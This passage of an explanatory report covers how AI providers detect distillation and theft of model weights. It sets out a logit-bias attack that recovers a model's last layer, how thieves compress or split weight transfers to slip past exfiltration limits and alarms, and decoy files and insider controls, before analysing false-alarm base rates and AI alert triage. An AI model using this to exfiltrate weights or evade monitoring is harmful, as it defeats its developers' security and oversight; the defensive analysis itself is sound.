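Ordinary software development can produce many of the same signals. After changing an AI product's settings, a company often runs a regression test, which repeats a fixed set of questions to check that nothing has got worse. The questions are nearly identical each time, cover the product's main tasks systematically and arrive in rapid bursts. Researchers also send standard tests through the API to compare models. A popular product may send millions of requests built from one template, and a company with separate accounts for its teams or clients may send them from many accounts that share a payment card.

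An anonymous complaint from November 2026 shows how such a mistake might look to a customer. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News asking how a company could prove it was not distilling Claude. The writer said that Anthropic had accused their firm and given it 24 hours to respond, that the firm trained no models, and that automated regression tests might have caused the alarm.

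None of this has been confirmed, and someone who really was distilling a model could tell the same story. The writer didn't publish Anthropic's message or reply to questions in the discussion, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by November 26.

If the account is true, the firm would have had difficulty proving it. It could show its test questions, the software that runs them and a schedule that matches the bursts in Anthropic's logs. This would explain the traffic, but the firm could still have added the answers to a training set afterwards. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from training models on Claude's outputs without permission, but that training would take place on the customer's own computers, which Anthropic's logs don't cover.

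Measures against distillation also affect customers who are not suspected of it. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning often contains the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. If a provider hides the reasoning, an agent that has stopped following instructions may run longer before anyone intervenes.

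## Detecting the theft of model weights

To detect someone copying the weight files, a provider has to monitor its storage and outgoing traffic, because the account records and query patterns that expose distillation don't help. The other way to steal weights is to calculate them from the model's answers, which takes millions of API requests that the provider can record.

Researchers have measured how well the calculation works and what it costs, but there is much less evidence about detection. No company appears to have published a detection rate or a false positive rate for weight theft by either route, so most of what follows relies on arithmetic, expert opinion and a few incidents.

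### Calculating one layer from the answers

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that an ordinary API customer could recover the last layer of several OpenAI models. This layer turns the model's internal result into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × g

Here *g* is a list of *h* numbers that the earlier layers compute from the prompt, and *W* is a table of weights with one row per token. The number *h*, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. The LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

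The 32,000 scores therefore contain far less information than 32,000 independent numbers would. If a model had a width of 2, the scores for a third prompt would be a weighted sum of the scores for the first two (unless those two were multiples of each other), however large the vocabulary. In general, once someone has collected scores for *h* different prompts, further prompts add no new information, so they can find the width by counting the prompts needed to reach that point. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, this count was almost exactly 2,048, the true width. A standard matrix calculation on the same scores then gives *W*, except that its columns are mixed together in an unknown way.

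Commercial APIs don't return a score for every token, but OpenAI and Google offered two features that together let customers work out the scores. They returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens, and they offered logit bias, a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely, for instance to keep a word out of the answer. Carlini and colleagues used logit bias to raise tokens into the visible group, where they could measure four per request. Measuring a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens this way takes 12,500 requests for a single prompt. A model with a width of 1,024 needs at least 1,024 prompts, or 12.8 million requests, which fits the figure of under 20 million that they report for OpenAI's ada.

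| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiment in advance and confirmed the widths. The last two costs are estimates because the researchers chose not to extract those layers. They deleted the data they had collected from the other models.

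Recovering a model's last layer is far from stealing the whole model. In LLaMA 65B, the last layer holds about 262 million weights (32,000 × 8,192), or 0.4% of the 65 billion total, which is not enough to run the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because the calculations there are not linear. Attacks that recover whole networks work only on small ones with a simpler structure.

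### Removing a feature instead of watching it

Requests of this kind should stand out in a log because thousands of them repeat one prompt, ask for very little text, and differ only in which tokens they favour, until they have covered the whole vocabulary. A customer who uses logit bias to control a product's wording would more likely send many different prompts that favour the same few tokens. Because the suspicious pattern is in the request settings, a detector that analyses only the meaning of prompts, as the MMD detector does, would miss it. To detect it, a provider has to log those settings too.

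OpenAI and Google changed their APIs instead, after the researchers had warned them. The paper doesn't describe each company's changes in detail, but it lists the options. A provider can remove logit bias, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refuse requests that combine it with log-probabilities. OpenAI had already stopped users from combining two other features in 2023. Refusing requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it, because a slower version needs only logit bias.

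A restriction of this kind, like Anthropic's check on edited conversations, works without identifying the attacker or linking their accounts, whereas monitoring has to do both. Carlini and colleagues considered capping the number of logit-bias requests per prompt. They found that enforcing the cap against an attacker with many accounts would require the provider to pool every user's queries, and that this pooling raises privacy concerns. They also warned that attackers have often defeated the query detectors proposed for earlier kinds of model theft, but they didn't test a detector against their own attack.

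Removing logit bias would also take it away from researchers and companies that use it for legitimate work. A provider can only restrict a feature it knows to be dangerous. A second research group independently found the same weakness at about the same time, so an outsider with worse intentions could have found it too. Monitoring for unusual use of API settings is most valuable for detecting attacks that exploit a feature no one has yet reported as dangerous.

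Carlini and colleagues also suggest that the provider add fake dimensions to the last layer to mislead attackers, so that GPT-2 Small, for example, appears to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. The false width could also work as a honey record, because anyone who published it would probably have obtained it by running the attack.

### What the size of the files is worth

The weights of a leading model can take up a terabyte or more, so they take much longer to transfer than a stolen password. Transferring one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

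A thief may not need the full terabyte. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, advises companies to treat the effective size of the weights as at most a tenth of their size in memory. Weights stored at four bits each still work reasonably well, and part of a model may be useful by itself. The last column of the table follows this advice.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 100 gigabytes |
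|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 29 years |

A limit on outgoing traffic detects nothing by itself. It gives an alarm time to work. The amount a thief can take before the defender stops them is

amount taken = transfer rate × time until someone stops it

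If a security team needs 24 hours to notice a transfer and cut it off, a thief limited to 10 megabits per second can take 108 gigabytes. That is about a tenth of the original file, but enough for an entire 100-gigabyte copy. To keep the loss below 1% of that smaller copy, the team would have to lower the limit to about 0.1 megabits per second or react within about 15 minutes.

Limits that low are impossible for the service as a whole. If a provider's models write a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, they send out 4 terabytes of ordinary answers, several times the size of the weights. The limit therefore has to apply to the machines and connections that can read the weights, with a separate path for answers that lets only text through.

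RAND describes how a company could limit the data its own researchers take from a server that holds the weights. Researchers upload code to the server, which sends back no more than 400 kilobytes per hour, or 1 gigabyte per person per month. Under the monthly quota, one researcher would need more than eight years to move 100 gigabytes. Fifty researchers working together could do it in two months, so RAND also suggests capping the number of accounts with a quota, for example at 50.

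The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Both could be right about different companies, since a limit barely hinders researchers who need only a few numbers back from each experiment but greatly hinders those who routinely move large files.

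### From proposals to company standards

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic from the secure environments that hold its weights. The limits were part of the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, defined in Anthropic's own safety policy, that it applied to Claude Opus 4. Security systems can block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth.

Anthropic called these controls "preliminary" and expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. Its accompanying report doesn't include the limits or how often they stopped a legitimate transfer. According to the report, setting the limits had an early benefit because it forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. An alarm for unusual traffic depends on that knowledge.

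Some very large transfers are legitimate, since a company copies its full weights whenever it sets up a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each such copy and set the number of copies in advance. The alarm can then check transfers against these approvals, which should produce fewer mistakes than judging by volume alone.

RAND arranges its measures in five security levels. The lowest includes a log of which account accessed the weights and when. The third, meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, adds automated detection of unusual traffic. The fourth builds output limits into hardware, so that they don't depend on software that an intruder might control. At the fifth, the company keeps all weights it isn't using in production on a completely isolated network. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach this level.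 The levels are based on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed about the first two and disagreed increasingly about the higher ones. RAND did not test the measures against attackers, so the levels are informed judgements about what should work.

Company and government standards overlap. RAND's third level includes NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard lists RAND's report and joint guidance from US and allied security agencies among the documents Anthropic aims to follow.

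RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind a model and listed 44 ways to steal them. Someone can pass an insight to an outsider in a brief conversation, so limits on outgoing data offer almost no protection. RAND also wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, but this does not establish that they are.

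### Alarms on access and decoy files

An alarm could also go off when someone opens the weight files, before any data leaves. But legitimate programs open these files constantly, because every server has to load the weights before it can run the model. A useful alarm therefore has to recognise unauthorised reads rather than go off at every read.

Anthropic's two-party control makes the theft of weights easier to detect. An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires after a limited time. Any access outside an approved period is therefore suspicious, however little data is involved. Anthropic says it also monitors access to the weights, collects security records centrally and sends automated alerts about unusual activity, but nobody outside the company knows how well these alerts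 work.

Alerts can fail when an intruder has valid credentials, as a case from October 2026 shows for ordinary data rather than model weights. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that someone used credentials belonging to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for it. Uber said its alerts never went off. The intruder's activity presumably looked like Fireworks AI's own.

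Nobody has a valid reason to open a decoy weight file, so any access to it is suspicious. RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee is authorised to use, keeping it secret from most employees, and setting an alert for any access. RAND adds that many experts believe such traps are ineffective. Anthropic reports using honeypots, systems set up to attract intruders, but doesn't say whether any of them contain fake weights. Decoy weight files are therefore still a proposal, supported only indirectly by trials of decoys in ordinary networks.

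A fake weight file would have some advantages over a fake password. It is hard to overlook because few other files are as large, and a thief who copies it wastes time. Under a limit of 10 megabits per second, copying a one-terabyte decoy would occupy the connection for nine days. But a thief who already knows where the real weights are has no reason to access the decoy.

The company's own software could also set off the decoy. RAND recommends searching the network regularly for unauthorised copies of the weights, and a good search would find the decoy. Backup programs might read it too. The security team would have to tell these programs to ignore the file and keep the list of exceptions secret.

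### Insiders who are allowed to use the weights

Most of these measures work least well against an employee with legitimate access. The access alarm does not go off, because both the person and the action are approved. The decoy is unlikely to tempt someone who works with the real files. A second person's approval helps only if that person can judge whether the stated reason is true.

Limits on outgoing data are more reliable because they apply to honest and dishonest users alike, but they work only if every route to the weights has one. RAND points out that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals doesn't meet its requirements, because the software gives users full access to the weights. To close this gap, a company must either change how its researchers work or restrict these tools to a room with no outside connections, where guards stop people from bringing storage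 devices in or out.

Developers can also reduce the number of people with access to the weights. RAND's third security level would let at most 20 people copy them. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with any access fell to the low tens, while others thought such cuts were unnecessary or unworkable.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covered insiders but explicitly excluded those who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic said it would continue to improve its protections against this more dangerous group.

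Colleagues may notice warning signs that software misses. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This figure is not a detection rate, and the observations didn't necessarily lead to the arrests, but it suggests that a simple way to report concerns is worth having.

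### Smaller files and divided transfers

An intruder may compress the weights or move them in pieces. This is a serious problem for an alarm triggered by one enormous transfer, but less so for a limit on the total amount transferred, because the pieces add up to the same amount. RAND recommends totaling unusual activity across each user's sessions, and across all users in a given period, so that splitting the work between sessions or accounts doesn't hide it.

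Compression reduces the amount of data a thief must move. RAND allows for a tenfold reduction, so the defender has to make every limit ten times stricter. That allowance could be too small if researchers find better ways to shrink models. RAND warns that the whole approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous, since their weights might fit within a normal working day's traffic.

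Alarms on storage and decoy files work regardless of what an intruder does to the files later, because the intruder has to read them first. Alarms on storage and limits on traffic therefore cover different failures, and a company has good reason to use both. RAND also recommends flagging large outputs that aren't readable text, because weights sent out through the channel for the model's answers would look nothing like a conversation.

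### Leaks that become public

Once the weights are on a download site, limits and alarms can only help to reconstruct what happened. The owner can usually recognise the model easily because a direct copy, unlike a student model trained on the original's answers, makes almost the same predictions as the original on any input, and the owner can test as many inputs as it likes.

Finding out which copy leaked is harder. If a provider gives the same files to 20 partners, a leaked copy could have come from any of them. The provider can instead make tiny changes to the weights, different for each partner, and record them. The changes in a leaked copy then point to one partner, much as a different canary string for each recipient does for a dataset. They can't show whether that partner published the files or had them stolen, and they are useful only if they survive compression.

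At least one company has watermarked weights it gave to customers. In late January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and users noticed that it behaved much like models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an older model. He didn't say whether the watermark had helped to identify the customer.

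The best-known leak came a year earlier. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, a download link appeared on the forum 4chan. An alarm on Meta's own network could not have caught the leak, because Meta was sending the files out on purpose and the leak happened elsewhere.

In 2024, RAND counted these as one certain and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irreversibly. Both became known because someone published the files, so they are weak evidence of how often theft happens.

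On October 6, 2026, Fireworks AI discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The company said in its first notice that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). On October 24, intruders reached its development machines through a cloud provider that had been breached. Fireworks detected this the same day, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

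On November 9, Fireworks revised its account. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the investigation of the first intrusion found it had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Both Chinese-language reports describe the incomplete models as model weights. "Incomplete" could mean models still in training or only parts of the files, and Fireworks' wording doesn't make clear whether the intruders copied the weights or only had access to them.

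Model weights were probably not the main target of the October breaches at Fireworks. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a criminal group motivated by money, and Fireworks linked the attacks to a trade in stolen access to AI models. The company discovered the misuse of its credentials 34 days before the announcement that model weights were involved. In that time, a thief with a 10-megabit-per-second connection could have moved more than three terabytes.

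## False alarms and base rates

Traffic limits, decoys and query tests all raise alarms that somebody has to check, and nearly all the activity they monitor is innocent. Ordinary computer security has had this problem for decades, and *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the standard account of it. Axelsson argues that when attacks are rare, a detector's usefulness depends much more on how often it flags innocent activity than on how many attacks it catches.

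### Axelsson's argument

The argument concerns a small organisation with a few dozen computers, and it has four premises:

1. The computers write about 1,000,000 log records a day.
2. Intruders make about two attempts a day. Axelsson had no measured figure but thought this reasonable.
3. Each attempt leaves traces in about ten records, an estimate based on an earlier study of system logs.
4. One person, who has other duties, checks the alarms and will stop taking them seriously if about half are false.

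The first three premises put the base rate at 20 records in a million, or 1 in 50,000. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an alarm is real. In words, it is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms, real and false. In symbols,

P(attack | alarm) = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

where *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. The left side reads "the probability of an attack, given an alarm", which is the precision.

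Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Then *b* × *d* is 0.00002 and (1 − *b*) × *f* is about 0.00001, so two-thirds of the alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share falls to 58%. If the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

Axelsson concluded that such an organisation needs a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000. In the published tests he reviewed, every anomaly detector had a rate at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors, which look for known patterns of attack, came close to the required rate.

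The fourth premise had the least support. Axelsson took it from research on people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had done such experiments with intrusion alarms.

### An AI service with a 0.1% false positive rate

Suppose an AI provider has a million accounts and a detector that flags 90% of accounts attempting extraction and 0.1% of innocent ones. Both rates are assumptions, since no provider appears to have published both for any extraction detector.

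| Extracting accounts | Base rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, catching every attacker would raise precision only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 47%.

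A provider doesn't know its true base rate, but it can estimate precision directly by investigating a random sample of alarms. It can also raise precision by using the detector where attacks are more common. If 80 of the 100 extracting accounts are among the 50,000 newest, checking only those gives about 72 real alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 59%, but misses the 20 extracting accounts that are older. Anthropic made a similar choice when it first applied its check on edited conversations to new accounts on some models.

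The false positive rate can also change after testing. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a malware detector on three months of files and set its threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Over the next eleven months, the actual rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a rise to 0.62% would lower the precision in the example from 8% to 1.4%.

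### Requests, accounts and traffic windows

A false positive rate means little without its unit. Suppose 1,000 innocent developers send 1,000 requests each. The table applies the same 0.1% rate to three units.

| What the detector judges | Number of cases | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Windows of 1,500 requests | 667 | 0.7 |
| Accounts | 1,000 | 1 |

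Each request has a 99.9% chance of passing. If errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 of a developer's requests pass is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one is wrongly blocked. Someone who sends 10,000 requests is almost certain to have at least one wrongly blocked.

Judging whole windows produces fewer alarms, but each alarm covers 1,500 requests, perhaps from hundreds of customers, and the provider still has to find out which requests matter. Liu and colleagues measured 0.3% per window in the laboratory, which isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure of under 0.1% because that figure is presumably per request.

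The base rate also depends on whether the provider counts requests or accounts. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are extracting and send 1,000 requests each, while the innocent accounts send ten each. A detector flags 90% of extraction requests and 0.1% of innocent ones. It raises about 100,000 alarms, of which 90,000 are real, so its precision per request is 90%. But the 10,000 false alarms come from nearly 10,000 different customers, so only about 1% of the flagged accounts are extracting. The detector might be good enough for blocking individual requests, but if the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban about a hundred innocent customers for each attacker.

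### Errors that fall on the same customers

Counting alarms per account would solve the problem in that example, because an extracting account sets off about 900 alarms and an innocent one rarely sets off more than one. But this relies on false alarms occurring at random, and they usually don't, because a detector tends to repeat its mistake whenever the same kind of innocent behaviour recurs.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes a security tool that looked for the words "drop table", which can be a command to delete part of a database. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, so every sale set off the alarm. Canale found that a malware detector flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar software tools, but 29.9% of those built with tools missing from its training data.

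If all the wrong blocks among the same 1,000 developers fell on ten of them, with 10% of their requests flagged, the overall rate would still be 0.1%. Only 1% of developers would experience a wrong block, instead of 63%, but each of them would have about 100. A provider that bans accounts after ten alarms would ban all ten developers, whereas if the errors were spread randomly, each developer's chance of a ban would be about one in nine million.

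A low average false-alarm rate can hide a group of users who are wrongly flagged more often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system for blocking dangerous requests, such as those about chemical weapons. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. A sample of that size may include very few chemists, so the researchers also tested the system on everyday and scientific chemistry questions. A provider trying to detect extraction would need to run similar tests on requests from companies that run automated checks, researchers who compare models, and people who ask for long quotations.

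### Combining signals

Bayes' rule is easier to apply to several pieces of evidence when it is written with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate / false positive rate)

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. An alarm from the example detector multiplies them by 900, giving about 1 to 11. A second, independent signal with the same rates multiplies them by 900 again, giving about 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%. Requiring both signals lowers the detection rate from 90% to 81%.

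The second multiplication is valid only if innocent accounts that set off one signal are no more likely than others to set off the second. If half of them also set off the second, because both signals respond to automated testing, then 0.05% of innocent accounts set off both, instead of 0.0001%, and the precision is only 14%. Adding a payment record to a test of the prompts is therefore likely to help more than adding another test of the same prompts.

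Roelofs (2024) reports that a model which combined weak alerts at an enterprise with more than 50,000 employees found all 592 attacks in the evaluation, with only two false positives. However, such a model can't find an attack that raised no alerts.

Evidence can also build up over time. Canale simulated the computer systems of a large company and kept a risk score for each person, device and program. Each new signal raises the score:

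new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight of the signal)

Three signals, each with a weight of 0.4, raise the risk from 0 to 0.40, then 0.64, then 0.78, which passes the alarm threshold of 0.7. A signal has a lower weight if its rule fires often. For example, a rule that fires 90 times a day counts a tenth as much as one that almost never fires. This weighting cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day without reducing the share of attacks found.

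The risk score also decays over time. When Canale lengthened its half-life from 1 hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day, because the score accumulated more innocent coincidences. This is a problem for an AI provider, since a slow distillation campaign can only be recognised over weeks. Long-term scores would have to rely on signals that innocent customers rarely produce even once.

### Two-stage screening

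A provider can run a test that uses few resources on every request and a more resource-intensive test on those it flags. Suppose the first test flags 99% of attacks and 10% of innocent requests. The second confirms 91% of the attacks it receives and 1% of the innocent requests. Together, the tests detect 90% of attacks (0.99 × 0.91) and have a false positive rate of 0.1% (0.10 × 0.01), and the second test runs on about a tenth of the traffic. Its 1% false positive rate has to hold for innocent requests that the first test flagged, which are harder to judge than average ones.

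Anthropic uses this design to block dangerous requests, though it hasn't described using this system against extraction. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can make more mistakes because it only passes an exchange on and doesn't refuse it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate version that sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The final version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of live use. At that rate, a developer who sends 1,000 harmless requests would have a 39% chance of at least one wrong refusal if errors were independent.

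*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a variant with two thresholds. A test that needs little compute classifies the cases that score below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a language model that needs more compute classifies only those in between. The provider can widen or narrow the middle range depending on how much compute it has available.

### Matching the response to the evidence

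The precision a provider needs depends on how it responds to an alarm. At odds of 1 to 11, acting on every alarm affects eleven innocent customers for each attacker. This is worthwhile only if the harm to each innocent customer is less than an eleventh of the benefit of stopping one attacker. A temporary rate limit may meet that condition, but a ban that takes a company's product offline probably does not.

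The table suggests responses for the cases worked out above.

| Evidence | Chance that the account is extracting | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm yet | about 0.01% | Ordinary logging |
| One anomaly alarm | 8% | Keep more detailed logs, limit speed for a while |
| Two overlapping signals | 14% | Have a person review the account |
| Two independent signals | 99% | Ban the account and allow an appeal |

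A provider can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers systems where few users are hackers, and proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. But an attacker could keep collecting answers during the wait, up to 860 more per account each day at the pace of Alibaba's busiest day.

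### When tripwires keep their advantage

A tripwire can have high precision even when attacks are very rare. Suppose a honey record catches 20% of extracting accounts, and one innocent account in ten million sets it off. With 100 attackers among a million accounts, it raises 20 real alarms and 0.1 false ones on average. The anomaly detector in the example finds 90 attackers but also raises 1,000 false alarms.

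The tripwire loses its advantage if even a small share of innocent accounts set it off. At one in 10,000, it raises 100 false alarms and its precision drops to 17%. This could happen if AI agents try every key they find, backup programs read a decoy weight file, or a canary string spreads across the web.

Very low false positive rates are also hard to demonstrate. If a detector raises no alarms in *n* independent innocent cases, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A decoy trial with a few hundred clean runs can rule out a rate of about 1%, but ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. The defender can calculate the chance of an accidental match with a random string, but not how often innocent people and programs will come across that string.

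### Anomaly detection in practice

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors based on machine learning while organisations used so few. They argued that machine learning is best at recognising things similar to its training examples, as a spam filter does after training on both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector usually has examples only of normal traffic, so it works as intended only if those examples cover nearly everything innocent users might do.

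They also pointed out that a shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, whereas each false alarm about an attack takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Training data is scarce, and normal network traffic varies enormously. A detector can also flag traffic as unusual without showing whether it is harmful, a problem called the "semantic gap". Sound evaluation is difficult, partly because organisations seldom share real traffic.

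Research tests can make detectors look better than they are. Axelsson noted that in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military research agency, detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms did not rise. He suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the innocent traffic. According to *After the Breach* (2024), researchers who rebuilt three detectors from published work found that only one raised few enough alarms for practical use. That one labelled a computer's whole activity record as malicious, which gave the analyst little idea where to look.

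Most alerts still come from fixed rules and signatures, as Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) observe, although experts were already forecasting the end of rule-based detection in 2010. Rules also raise far more alerts than there are attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 115 million alerts from a US supercomputing centre over four years and linked only 0.01% of them to successful attacks. Failed attempts caused about 27%, and 2.3% of the targeted addresses accounted for 55% of the alerts. Only seven of the eleven successful attacks in that period set off any alert.

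Nearly half the alerts (49%) were benign triggers, meaning that a rule correctly matched legitimate activity. Many came from security tests by outside specialists. Alahmadi and colleagues had found the same distinction in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's alarms. They first surveyed 20 practitioners, of whom 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. They then interviewed 21 people from seven centres, one of whom put false positives at 99% of alarms. The interviews suggested that most false positives were benign triggers rather than faults in the tools. Managers had helped recruit the participants, so the study is better evidence of what kinds of false alarms occur than of how common they are.

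Benign triggers are likely to be a large part of the problem for AI services too. For example, a company's nightly regression tests are repetitive and systematic, so a detector that looks for those patterns can measure the traffic correctly and still raise a false alarm. More precise measurement would not prevent this. The provider needs context to recognise the traffic as harmless, such as a record that this customer runs such tests.

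### What false alarms do to analysts

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, ran the kind of study that Axelsson had found missing. They recruited 52 people through a university's computing courses, mailing lists and security office, and analysed results from 51. Each participant saw 50 simulated alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time, and decided which to pass to a senior analyst. Half the alarms were false for one randomly chosen group, and 86% were false for the other.

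| | Half of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant. Layman and Roden conclude that fewer false alarms would make analysts more accurate, but the nearly identical shares of correct decisions are evidence against this. Bayes' rule accounts for most of the fall in precision. The medians imply that participants in the first group passed on roughly 21% of the false alarms. At the same rates, someone in the second group would pass on about six of the seven real alarms and nine of the 43 false ones, for a precision of about 39%.

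The extra time is better evidence that false alarms hurt performance. Participants in the second group took an average of 21 seconds per alarm, compared with 16 in the first. A session of less than an hour can't show how people respond after months of false alarms, and 86% is far below the share of alerts at the supercomputing centre that were unrelated to a successful attack.

### AI triage

AI models can now do some of this checking. In Canale's experiments, each judgement cost less than a cent, so checking a thousand false alarms a day would cost under $10. This greatly weakens Axelsson's premise that one busy person has to read every alarm, but it introduces the risk that a model will label real attacks as false alarms.

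Canale gave two Google models the alarms from the simulated company. They closed about 90% of the false ones, which raised precision from 57% to 88%, but they also closed every alarm for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected. Limiting the model's authority worked better. In the improved system, the most serious alarms went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when it was highly confident. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day over three simulated periods, and the model missed none of the 25 detected attacks that depended on its judgement. In three further periods, it missed four.

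*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs for AI triage on 1,247 alerts, including 225 from attacks. Every design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The models often searched for related activity, found none, and closed the alert for that reason. The researchers then built a system that requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. In this system, one model proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third decides. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

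That test was easier than most real triage. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and never fired on innocent activity in the sample, so passing on every alert from those rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts. Attacks also made up 18% of the sample, whereas only 0.01% of alerts at the supercomputing centre were linked to successful attacks. The published figures imply that the new system passed on about 1.1% of harmless alerts. If the same rates held at the centre, only about 1% of the alerts it passed on would be real.

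*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 classified alerts with 97–98% accuracy on two datasets and wrongly flagged none of the 80 harmless alerts. But a sample of 80 is too small to rule out a false positive rate of nearly 4%.

### Which problems carry over to AI services

An AI provider has more information than most network defenders. It can read the requests and answers, connect them to an account and payment record, and ask the customer for an explanation. It can also train a classifier on past campaigns to look for similar ones, the kind of task Sommer and Paxson considered suitable for machine learning. Detection is also easier when the target is narrow, such as requests to decrypt hidden reasoning.

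A provider has more data for training a detector than outside researchers do, but its examples of attacks come only from campaigns it caught.

A provider can also reduce the harm from false alarms by starting with mild responses. Refusing one answer does much less harm than closing an account, so the provider can do it on weaker evidence.

The variety of normal traffic is as much of a problem for AI services as for networks, as Khilar's test showed when the MMD detector raised many false alarms on real conversations. The semantic gap may be even wider for AI services, because harmless testing and distillation can produce the same requests. They differ in whether someone later trains a model on the answers, which the provider can't see in its logs.

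Providers can evaluate a detector by running it on live traffic before they act on its alarms, as Anthropic did with its classifiers for dangerous requests. They can then investigate a random sample of the alarms and break down the errors by type of customer. No provider appears to have published such an evaluation of an extraction detector.

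## Attackers who know about the detector

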